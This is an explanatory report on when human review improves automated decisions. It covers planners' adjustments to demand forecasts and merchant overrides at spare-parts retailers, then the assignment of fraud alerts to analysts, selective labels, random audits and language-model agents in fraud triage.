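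Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, watched this routine at three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production usually met to review the system's forecasts alongside promotion plans, weather forecasts and news from customers, and agreed on the final numbers. According to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, the drug company among the four held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. The food company changed 91% of its forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, or about 22 seconds for each in a 40-hour week, and they changed about 8% of them.

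A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early and, once they are tired, approve the later ones with little scrutiny. In such a meeting, a product's place on the agenda determines whether it gets a proper review. Fildes and Goodwin advise starting with the most important products.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the error of the system's forecast minus the error of the final forecast. It is positive when planners improve on the system and negative when they make the forecast worse. Companies often measure the error as a mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales. Here are four months for an invented product:

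| Month | System forecast | Planner's forecast | Sales | System's error | Planner's error | Value added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 525 | 540 | 500 | 5% | 8% | −3 |
| February | 500 | 420 | 400 | 25% | 5% | +20 |
| March | 480 | 600 | 500 | 4% | 20% | −16 |
| April | 510 | 570 | 600 | 15% | 5% | +10 |
| Average | | | | 12.25% | 9.5% | +2.75 |

In January the planner raised the forecast slightly on a hunch, and sales fell. In February a customer had cancelled an order, information the system couldn't have had. The March promotion raised sales above the system's forecast, but by 20 units, not 120. In April the planner was right about the direction but a little too cautious. The average gain of 2.75 points combines two changes that helped and two that did harm. Leaving the January and March forecasts alone would have added 7.5 points.

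A positive figure can also mean that the system is poor. When planners at the retailer lowered a forecast, they cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5% on these products. The retailer might therefore have gained more from better software than from better reviewing. Companies should compare both the system's forecasts and the planners' forecasts with a simple rule like this before they credit the planners.

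### What planners' changes have done to accuracy

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, applying the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward changes were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the system lacked, which is the usual reason for having them review forecasts. They seemed to respond to cues that had little or nothing to do with future sales. One such cue, according to *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), is a large error in the previous forecast. If that error was due to chance, correcting for it makes the next forecast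 worse.

Results differ widely between companies. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the analysis in which the figure for improved accuracy, apparently the share of products, ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. A company therefore can't tell from the average of "just over half" whether its own planners help, and has to calculate this from its own records.

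The forerunner of this analysis was Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, planners improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger changes tended to help more, small ones often did harm, and upward changes did worse than downward ones. The 2006 working paper, which also covers three manufacturers and a retailer, gives the errors before and after planners made a change:

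| | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by a third, because a minority of very bad increases outweighed many modest improvements. The planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to raise, since the system's forecasts for these products were typically about 10% too low. After the changes, the forecasts were typically about 9% too high, so the planners had raised them about twice as much as they should have.

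About 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction, meaning the forecast should not have been raised at all. Planners who raised a forecast were right about the direction 55% of the time when the change was small, little better than chance, and 74% of the time when it was larger. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only with good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Late promotion effects don't seem to be the cause, because 43% of upward changes in the period after a wrong-way change also went the wrong way.

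Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward changes, planners would have cut the average error by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. They consider a ban on upward changes unrealistic for most companies, because promotions raise sales and somebody has to allow for them.

The retailer's result for upward changes is so bad partly because its planners often estimated how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and called that number a forecast. When expected sales are 500 units, 550 may be a sensible estimate of the stock needed, but ordering software that adds its own reserve will then add a second one. Fahimnia and colleagues point out that forecasters let targets for product availability raise their forecasts even when told to predict only sales. In their experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high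 targets had a stronger effect during promotions.

The pattern persists with better forecasting systems. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million machine-learning forecasts for a large European retailer in 2019. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, large reductions were rarer and generally better, and on average planners' changes did not improve accuracy. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved half of those. They tended to adjust for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. When they had information that was unavailable to the system, such as a local event or a competitor's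 plans, the chance of an improvement rose above 70%. Planners therefore have a much stronger case for an override when they have a specific reason like these than when a number just looks wrong.

Planners may also judge a system more harshly because it is labelled AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. People made larger corrections after poor forecasts from a system labelled AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. They also made smaller changes as the system improved, so a retailer may see the most overrides just after a launch.

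### Two experiments with spare parts

Accuracy is only a stand-in for what a retailer wants, and comparing changed forecasts with unchanged ones is unreliable because planners choose which to change. Two field experiments at spare-parts retailers avoided both problems by measuring profit with and without interventions by merchants (also called buyers), the staff who decide which parts the stores carry. The interventions raised profit in one experiment and lowered it in the other.

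The first appears in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Kesavan and Kushwaha, and George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes how it worked. A car-parts retailer had a tool that predicted demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and marked poor sellers for removal from the shelves. Merchants rejected more than half of these decisions and kept the parts. For 12 months, the retailer followed their overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. It needed this comparison because it could not observe what a part would have sold in a store that had dropped it, which is the selective labels problem again. Profit was 5.77% lower where the retailer followed the merchants.

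In the second experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain could act one step earlier, by changing the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could do this than when the algorithm used its own forecasts. The details in the right-hand column below come from the paper's web appendix.

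| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decision to remove a part from a store | The demand forecast that the algorithm used |
| Scale | More than 30,000 parts | 17,476 parts, 24 merchants |
| How often they intervened | More than half of the removals | About 80% of established parts |
| Effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New parts with growing sales | Gain of more than 23% | Much larger gain than on other parts |
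| Older parts | Loss | Gain on high-margin parts, no clear effect on the rest |

Both experiments found that merchants were valuable for new parts. The tool had little or no sales history for these parts, but merchants could ask suppliers about demand. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and buy parts from the manufacturers, so suppliers see early demand for a part before independent shops do. Interviews for the 2020 study showed that merchants and suppliers talked about this all the time.

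### Whether the place of the gate explains the difference

The experiments differ most obviously in what the merchants overrode, and there are good reasons to think this matters. When a merchant raises a forecast, the algorithm still weighs the profit from a sale against the cost of holding stock. A merchant who cancels a removal replaces the whole calculation, including the parts that software does better. Errors in a forecast may also do less damage. Merchants in the 2025 experiment changed forecasts for established parts by roughly 13% to 17% on average, and some changes of that size would not alter the stocking decision, whereas every cancelled removal keeps a part in a store.

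But neither experiment isolated the effect of where the gate was placed, and the two differed in other ways. In 2020, merchants' overrides kept parts that the tool recommended removing, so nearly all of them assumed that demand would be higher than the tool predicted. In the accuracy studies, planners tend to be wrong when they make this kind of override. In 2025, merchants could raise or lower a forecast. The tools may also have differed in quality, and a weaker forecast leaves merchants more to correct. The first experiment compared stores, while the second compared products.

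The mix of products is a less convincing explanation. In 2020 most parts were mature or declining, so the loss on them outweighed the gain on new ones. But in 2025 new parts were only 3% of the products, and merchants still raised profit on established parts with high margins.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared the two positions directly, with a large language model in the merchant's place. A standard formula scored 0.445 on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, where a higher score means more profit. The score rose to 0.501 when the language model estimated demand and other unknowns and the formula calculated the order from them, and to 0.538 when the model could override the formula's recommended order. Overriding the final decision did better than changing the inputs, the reverse of what the two merchant experiments suggest.

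Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom. With the final say over the formula's orders, players scored 0.466, against 0.376 for the formula alone. With the final say over the combined system's orders, they scored 0.534, against 0.482 for that system alone. Players who could only give the system general guidance every four periods scored 0.464, so they added nothing. The game shows that a late override can add value, but players could not change a forecast and leave the rest to the formula, and they managed one product at a time, with no suppliers or store owners to please.

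Pressure from other people may explain some of the harm. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of stocking decisions for one product category at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode the model in 48% of decisions. Overrides that were probably mistakes made up 38% of all decisions, or nearly four in five overrides. Owners of independent stores wanted to hold less stock, and 37% of the overrides for their stores were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. When managers overrode downward, they often refused parts that would probably have sold. Moving the approval step from the stocking decision to the forecast would not remove this pressure, because a manager can please a store owner just as well by lowering the forecast.

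The stage at which planners step in is a plausible explanation, but not an established one. A retailer could test it by randomly assigning its own products to three groups, with planners able to override the forecast in one, the decision in another and neither in the third.

### When a change removes more error than it adds

Merchants can know something useful and still make forecasts worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Let ε be the error of the system's forecast, meaning the forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The new error is ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely errors scatter around their average, is

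var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term is never negative, so any set of changes that differ from product to product adds some scatter. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The scatter shrinks only if this effect is strong enough, that is, if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

The half arises because a change in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the error it is meant to correct. Suppose a forecast is 100 units too high. Lowering it by 150 leaves it 50 too low, which is an improvement, but lowering it by 250 leaves it 150 too low, which is worse than the original error. If merchants have no information about the errors, the covariance is zero and their changes only add noise.

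In the 2025 experiment, the variance of the merchants' changes was 2,361, so the changes could reduce the variance of the errors only if the covariance was below about −1,181. It was −2,065, and the variance of the errors fell by 1,768 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361, allowing for rounding). The merchants moved the average forecast by only 0.32 units, so nearly all of this improvement came from knowing which products the system had got wrong, rather than from correcting a constant error, which a company can do automatically by subtracting it.

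The same two figures can be used to check whether merchants overreacted. If the company had applied only a fraction k of every change, the best k would have been −cov(ε, η)/var(η), or 2,065/2,361, which is about 0.87. The merchants' changes were therefore close to the right size. The condition for reducing noise is equivalent to the best k being above one half. The manufacturers' upward changes were typically about twice as large as they should have been, which put them near that limit and fits their mixed results. Scaling such changes down can make better use of the information in them. The analysis of 147,000 forecasts found that planners' adjusted forecasts improved after a procedure removed their bias.

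A company can check the condition only afterwards, and only if it has kept the system's forecast, the planner's forecast and the sales for each product. To stop a bad override before it affects an order, the company has to predict whether the override will help. Baker, in the thesis *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add*, trained classifiers to make this prediction using data from a sporting goods retailer. The most useful signals were the accuracy of the system's past forecasts, the direction of the override, and its size relative to the ordinary random variation in the product's sales. Raising a forecast by 20 units is a large change if sales usually vary by 5 units, but a small one if they vary by 100. The predictions were right about 80% of the time. How useful that is depends on how many overrides fail, because if four in five did, a rule that rejected every override would also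 be right 80% of the time.

Studies disagree about whether people help more when demand is unpredictable. In the car-parts study in FM magazine, managers improved stocking decisions when expected demand was volatile. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse in a field experiment with 1,888 products at a Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. The 2006 working paper also found that changes worked better for products with steadier sales. The covariance may explain the disagreement. Volatile demand makes the system's errors larger, which gives people more to correct, but they can correct those errors only if they know the cause. A manager may have heard that a competitor is short of stock, for example, but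 usually can't identify the cause from a jagged sales graph alone.

A second reviewer is another possible safeguard, but supervisors may share the planners' optimism. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports experiments in which supervisors chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. Supervisors were too optimistic about revisions even when told how often revisions improved the forecast. They used this guidance more when it was broken down in more detail by the size and direction of the change, provided the success rates differed clearly.

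A simpler measure, recommended by Fildes and Goodwin, is to require planners to record a reason for every change. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to a language model that revises forecasts. The model can make only certain kinds of changes and must support them with evidence.

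### How many products are worth reviewing

Merchants in the 2025 experiment raised total profit, but most of the gain came from a small share of the products. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by gross margin (the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the profit margin on each unit). They estimated how much merchants' adjustments changed profit in each group, then ranked the groups by that effect and added up the gains. The first column of results below shows their running totals. The second shows running totals of the same estimates, ordered from highest to lowest gross margin.

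| Share of products reviewed | Share of total profit gain, best groups first | Share of total profit gain, highest margin first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 30% | 106.8% | 106.8% |
| 40% | 109.3% | 109.3% |
| 50% | 109.8% | 109.6% |
| 60% | 110.1% | 109.1% |
| 70% | 109.7% | 103.6% |
| 80% | 108.9% | 100.2% |
| 90% | 105.5% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

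Reviewing the best tenth of products produces 66% of the gain from reviewing everything, and reviewing the best fifth produces 97%. The gain peaks at 110% when merchants review the best six tenths, then falls back to 100% because adjustments to the remaining products lose money.

The first column ranks groups by their measured gains, which nobody knew when the experiment began. Sorting this way produces a curve that rises and then falls even if the differences between groups are pure chance, as long as some of the measured gains are negative. A retailer planning next year's reviews needs to rank groups by something it already knows, such as last year's margin. Ranking by margin selects the same first four tenths in the same order and captures 109.3% of the gain. The two columns differ noticeably only after that point, where a retailer would have little reason to continue. These estimates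 come from a single experiment, and the same groups might not gain as much in another year.

The peak at six tenths also shouldn't be read as a target. Only the first three groups showed a statistically significant gain, and the fourth, fifth and sixth together added about 3% of the total. The profit figures leave out what else the merchants could have done with the time. Reviewing every product meant an average of about 728 products for each of the 24 merchants. Reviewing only the top three tenths would have reduced that to about 218, and only the top fifth to about 146.

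High-margin products are the best candidates for review because more money is at stake, and the top fifth of products brought in 83% of the gross margin. The merchants also forecast low-margin products less well, so reviewing those could do harm as well as having little value. For products in the upper half by margin, the merchants' changes cut the average squared error, adjusted for the number of stores, from 2.55 to 1.81. In the lower half, the error rose from 2.18 to 2.69, although that increase could be due to chance. The merchants changed the forecasts for established products almost equally often in the two halves (82% and 79%), so they don't seem to have held back where they forecast less well.

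A company that looks only at accuracy can therefore misjudge its merchants. Across all established products, the average squared error was almost the same with merchants (2.25) as without them (2.26), because they improved forecasts for high-margin parts but worsened them for low-margin parts. They still raised profit, because the forecasts they improved were for the parts that earned the money. An average that weights every product equally would have put their forecast value added at about zero. Weighting each product's error by its margin would make the measure reflect profit more closely.

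Selecting products for review by last year's margin can miss new parts, which is where merchants helped most in both experiments. A new part may have had hardly any sales last year, so it can rank low even if it is about to sell well. In 2025, the 521 parts with growing sales had only about average total margins, so a cut-off at the top fifth would probably have left many of them out. Reviewing all 521 in addition to the top fifth would have added at most 22 products per merchant.

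## Fraud alerts: more cases than analysts can check

Analysts on a fraud team have different strengths, so a bank has to decide who reviews each alert as well as which alerts to review.

### Approve, hold or block

A bank can use two thresholds, like those described earlier, to approve an account application, decline it or hold it for an analyst. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the same three routes for payments.

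An application can wait a day or two for review. An instant transfer normally arrives within seconds, so an analyst can check it beforehand only if the bank delays it, which annoys honest customers. Each kind of case therefore needs its own time limit and a rule for cases that nobody has reviewed by then.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a model to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by bank employees, reports that the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and that three full-time analysts can investigate about 100, or at most one in 200. The bank sets its alert threshold at a score of 0.8, partly because a lower one would produce more alerts than the analysts can handle.

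Under the old system of fixed rules, OCBC had 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them. With the model, it had 302, and they confirmed 89%. Confirmed mules rose from about 129 a month to 269, while false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. These figures cover only one month of live use, and 302 alerts a month doesn't match the 100 reviews a week that the bank also reports. Probably few banks confirm such a high share of their alerts. Hong Kong's banking regulator reported that many banks with AI monitoring had adopted it mainly because of the overwhelming number of false alerts (HKMA, 2024).

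OCBC's 89% also depends on its analysts' own verdicts. Before deciding, they read a language model's summary of the customer's red flags. These summaries sometimes overstated how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may influence analysts, so automation bias could account for some of the confirmations.

### Estimating who will get a case wrong

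A simple way to distribute alerts is to assign them at random to the analysts on duty. DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) is instead designed to send each alert to the person most likely to handle it well. Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, present it in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). It extends learning to defer to several reviewers, each with a work limit.

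DeCCaF first trains a classifier on past alerts with known outcomes, to estimate the chance that a new alert is fraudulent. It then trains a second model to predict, from the alert's details and the analyst's identity, whether that analyst would decide the alert correctly. One model covers the whole team, so colleagues' records help it make predictions about an analyst with a short record. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is what a bank's records normally contain, whereas most earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every alert.

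The next step is to weigh the two kinds of error. Let λ be the cost of rejecting a legitimate application divided by the cost of accepting a fraudulent one. If λ is 0.057, a missed fraud costs as much as about 18 false alarms. For each alert and analyst, the expected cost, measured in missed frauds, is

expected cost = P(missed fraud) + λ × P(false alarm).

P(missed fraud) is the chance that the alert is fraudulent and the analyst clears it. P(false alarm) is the chance that the alert is legitimate and the analyst rejects it. An earlier version of the method calculates this cost directly. DeCCaF builds it into training by giving more weight to errors on fraudulent cases.

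Finally, a solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. Each alert goes to one analyst or to the classifier, and nobody receives more than their limit for the period. There are too many possible assignments for the solver to always prove it has found the best one, but in the tests it found no significant improvements after the first minute.

### Four alerts and two analysts

In this invented example, a missed fraud costs 1,000 euros and a false alarm costs 50, so λ is 0.05. Ana and Ben can each review two alerts. To keep the example simple, no alerts go to the classifier.

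| Alert | Ana misses a fraud | Ana raises a false alarm | Ana's expected cost | Ben misses a fraud | Ben raises a false alarm | Ben's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 10% | €20 | 2% | 10% | €25 |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | €15 | 1% | 20% | €20 |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | €20 | 7% | 20% | €80 |
| 4 | 2% | 10% | €25 | 9% | 10% | €95 |

If the software assigns alerts one at a time, each to the better analyst who still has room, Ana gets alerts 1 and 2. She then has no room left, so Ben gets 3 and 4, and the total expected cost is 20 + 15 + 80 + 95 = 210 euros. If the software assigns all four at once, Ben gets alerts 1 and 2 and Ana gets 3 and 4, for a total of 25 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 90 euros.

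Ana is better than Ben at every alert, so the best assignment depends on how much the bank loses by giving each alert to Ben instead. It loses only 5 euros on each of the first two alerts but 60 and 70 euros on alerts 3 and 4, so Ana's time is worth more on those. Assigning alerts one at a time would have given the same answer if alerts 3 and 4 had arrived first, but in the order shown it produced the worst of the six possible ways to give each analyst two alerts.

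Joint assignment delays review because the bank has to collect a batch before anyone can start. The delay is fine for account applications reviewed once a day. For payments on a short hold, the batches have to be small, so assigning them together helps less.

### What DeCCaF gained in tests

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate model raised the alerts, with its threshold set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared the alerts, about a tenth each. The tests covered six scenarios, each with its own team and 25 variations in training data and work limits.

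The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1. "One at a time" is an existing method that trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the analyst with the best prediction among those who can still take more.

| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Reject every alert | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One at a time | DeCCaF |
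|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% compared with the baselines, which is close to DeCCaF's lead over one-at-a-time assignment. That lead can't be attributed entirely to joint assignment, because the two methods also model the analysts differently.

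The result in the first scenario was inconclusive, with DeCCaF beating random assignment in only 14 of the 25 variations. Analysts there missed a fraud in 0.3% of their decisions, so the model had very few examples of the costliest mistake. Its ranking of which decisions would be correct was worse than chance, both in this scenario and in the other one with the same costs. DeCCaF still clearly beat random assignment in that other scenario, possibly because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

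### The best method depends on the team

The same group built a larger test set called FiFAR, the Financial Fraud Alert Review dataset. The published version contains the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on 30,000 cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues describe it in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, and their main finding is that the ranking of assignment methods changes considerably depending on which analysts are available.

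The earlier paper, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for several kinds of team. Standard analysts rely on the model's score and about twelve details of the application. "Agreeing" analysts follow the score closely, "sparse" ones use only a few details, and "unfair" ones are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The table shows each team's total errors, expressed as an equivalent number of missed frauds, when the team could review up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications. Without any reviewers, the total was 918.

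| Team | Random assignment | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Assigning all cases together worked best for the three kinds of analyst whose behaviour was easiest to predict. For the standard and mixed teams, random assignment was better than either method that tried to match cases to people. With standard analysts, assigning all cases together did worse than assigning them one at a time. A solver optimises for the estimates it receives, so if those are poor, it probably favours analysts whose error rates look low only by chance. A bank should therefore compare any assignment method with random assignment on its own team before relying on it.

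The unfair team had the lowest costs in the table. Under joint assignment, its rate of wrongly declined applications was about four times as high for one age group as for the other, compared with three times for the model alone. A bank that judged its reviewers only by the cost of errors would have preferred this team, even though it treated customers least equally.

### What simulated analysts leave out

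To simulate an analyst's decision, the software takes the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application and the model's score. In the DeCCaF tests, Alves and colleagues also required each analyst's decisions to cost less, on average, than rejecting every alert. The tests therefore assume that analysts are useful and measure only how well each method distributes the work.

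Simulated analysts don't get tired or rush when the queue grows, and they can't phone a customer. The published FiFAR paper reports that they resemble real experts in consistency and in how often they agree with one another. But an assignment method has to predict which cases each person will get wrong, and two teams with the same rate of agreement can make their mistakes on different cases. Alves and colleagues say that a bank would need real analysts' decisions to train such a system.

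Most of the evidence from real fraud reviewers, including the two examples below, does not show whether matching alerts to reviewers works better than assigning them at random. The 2023 FiFAR paper cites work by Amarasinghe and colleagues on online shopping fraud as evidence that a model's advice may make reviewers faster and more accurate. OCBC's figures, which also come from real analysts, compare two ways of raising alerts.

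A live trial would also have to deal with the fact that giving the best analyst the hardest cases raises that person's error rate, possibly above a colleague's. Alves and colleagues, who point out this problem, suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows fair comparisons and provides data for retraining. Otherwise, the system learns how good each analyst is only on the kinds of alert it already sends them.

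### Retraining on reviewed alerts

The fraud model has the same problem with payments, because it gets no labels for kinds of fraud that it scores too low for review. If the bank leaves unreviewed payments out of the training data, retraining includes no examples that would correct those scores. If the bank counts unreviewed payments as legitimate, retraining pushes the scores towards zero, except where a victim complains.

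*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that this can go badly wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. The paper considers decisions such as loans, where the lender learns the outcome only for applicants it accepts. In the proof's example, every accepted case turns out well, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed. That model can be arbitrarily far from the one retraining would reach if all outcomes were known.

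OCBC's training data had 1,680 confirmed mules and 496 customers whom investigators had cleared. To make the mix more realistic, the bank added unlabelled customers and counted them as non-mules, until there were five non-mules for every mule. Most of the non-mules were therefore people nobody had investigated. Since mules are rare, nearly all of these labels are probably correct. The wrong ones are likely to be concentrated among the kinds of mule that the old rules missed, and the model then learns to classify those as non-mules.

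The same gap affects the bank's estimate of how many mules it misses. In tests on past data, about one mule in five scored below the threshold, but those tests covered only cases that someone had reviewed. The share of mules below the threshold could be higher across all 20,000 to 30,000 weekly cases.

Labels can also be late. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a check of 20 flagged accounts, all of which the platform had deactivated. Many were banned under later fraud cases, so those accounts were not on the list of known fraudsters when the system flagged them. An evaluation that day would have counted these correct alerts as false alarms, and a model trained on that day's labels would have learned to treat the accounts as legitimate.

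Statistical corrections for data that covers only reviewed cases usually assume that the recorded details explain which cases people chose to review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the person deciding saw something the model didn't, such as a judge noticing how a defendant behaved. A fraud analyst who picks a case after a worrying phone call creates the same problem. Without the assumption, the paper can generally only narrow the answer to a range.

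### What it costs to learn about the rest

Randomly selecting some cases for review avoids this problem, because the choice no longer depends on what a person happened to notice. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) propose that insurers draw claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated chance of fraud. In their simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest estimates could stop the model from learning the true pattern, while the model appeared to learn it when claims were drawn at random. They conjecture when this method works but do not prove it.

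When fraud is rare, a proportional draw can find far fewer frauds than choosing the highest scores. For example, an insurer might have 10,000 claims, of which 100 have a 50% chance of fraud and the rest 0.5%. With time for 50 investigations, it would find about 25 frauds by choosing the highest scores. A proportional draw would find about 13, because the low-scoring group is so large that it would receive about half of the investigations. The insurer may therefore want to use the draw for only some of its investigations.

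Deng uses random audits to decide when a bank may let the system act alone. The bank sets a limit on errors, for example that at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. It audits a random share of payments and waits to learn which were fraudulent. It then calculates an upper bound on the error rate and adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since the audited payments were made. The system may approve payments automatically only if the total is within the limit, and people review the rest.

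In one example using e-commerce payments, 6,643 audits had turned up 85 frauds, and the upper bound was 1.906%, just low enough to allow automatic approval below a certain score. Of the 3,267 payments that day, the system approved 2,777 and sent 490 to analysts, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones. People reviewed 24% of all payments. The evidence did not support any automatic blocking that day.

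More auditing reduces the workload only up to a point. On the same dataset, with outcomes arriving after three days, the share of payments that people had to review changed like this:

| Share of payments audited | Share reviewed by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With 5% audited, the bank had too little evidence to automate much. At 20% and 30%, the audits took up the time automation saved. On the two other datasets, of card and cryptocurrency transactions, workload was lowest at a 20% audit rate when outcomes were known immediately.

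These results assume that fraud doesn't change between the audit and the decision. Deng proves that past audits alone can't guarantee today's error rate, because fraudsters may have changed their methods since. The bank has to assume a maximum speed of change, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. The audits in the example were 15 days old on average. If the fraud rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the bank would have to add an allowance of 0.76 points, bringing the total to 2.67%, which is over the limit. With that allowance, automatic decisions on the e-commerce data fell from 84% of payments to 5%.

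Deng simulated the audits on old datasets in which all the outcomes were already known. OCBC's team would have to review 2,000 to 3,000 cases a week to audit 10% of them, but it has capacity for about 100. If it spent 10 of those 100 reviews on random cases with scores below the threshold, and one such case in 1,000 were a mule, it would find one mule about every two years. A 2% limit is also far too loose for ordinary card payments, where fraud is so rare that approving every payment would meet it.

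A bank can rely less on labels by looking for patterns among accounts. The method in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* needs no labels, and analysts review merchants instead of individual users. In one day's data, a stricter threshold cut high-risk merchants from 84 to 7 without losing any of the known fraudsters the method had caught. Those seven alerts covered 466 suspicious users. But only about 56% of known fraudsters showed the signal the method detects, so it couldn't find the others at any threshold.

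### Agents that close alerts

Banks have begun to use language-model agents, which can search records and write up a case, to do part of an analyst's work. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's claim that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. Faster research saves work whether an analyst or an agent makes the final decision. Letting an agent close alerts before a person sees them is riskier, because a real case that it dismisses may go unnoticed.

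*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives a sample profile in which an agent investigates an alert from start to finish and recommends an outcome, but an analyst must approve before anyone closes the case. The agent may not freeze an account or contact the customer, and it must never invent facts in its report.

Test results support some caution. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model given only limited information about each money-laundering alert had an F1 score of 0.41, lower than conventional classifiers. A system that also retrieved evidence and checked the model's reasoning scored 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the best of the other methods. Access to records therefore matters a great deal, and using a more capable model won't make up for missing records.

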